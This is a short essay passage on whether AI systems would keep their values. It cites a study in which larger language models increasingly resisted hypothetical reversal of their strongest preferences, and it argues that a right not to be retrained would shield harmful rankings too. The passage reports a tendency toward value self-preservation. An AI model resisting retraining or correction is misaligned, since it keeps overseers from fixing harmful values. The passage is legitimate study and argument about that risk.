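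This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a powerful AI would throw off its values as soon as it could. But it applies equally to bad values. A Babyeater would refuse a pill that made it merciful, for the same reason that we would refuse the Psychopathy Pill. Some evidence suggests that language models are similar. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. The larger the model, the more its choices went against reversing its strongest preferences. They stress that this doesn't show models resisting actual changes. If this pattern did carry over to behaviour, a legal right not to be retrained would protect a ranking on which one Japanese life is worth ten American ones as much as it would protect a system's concern for people.
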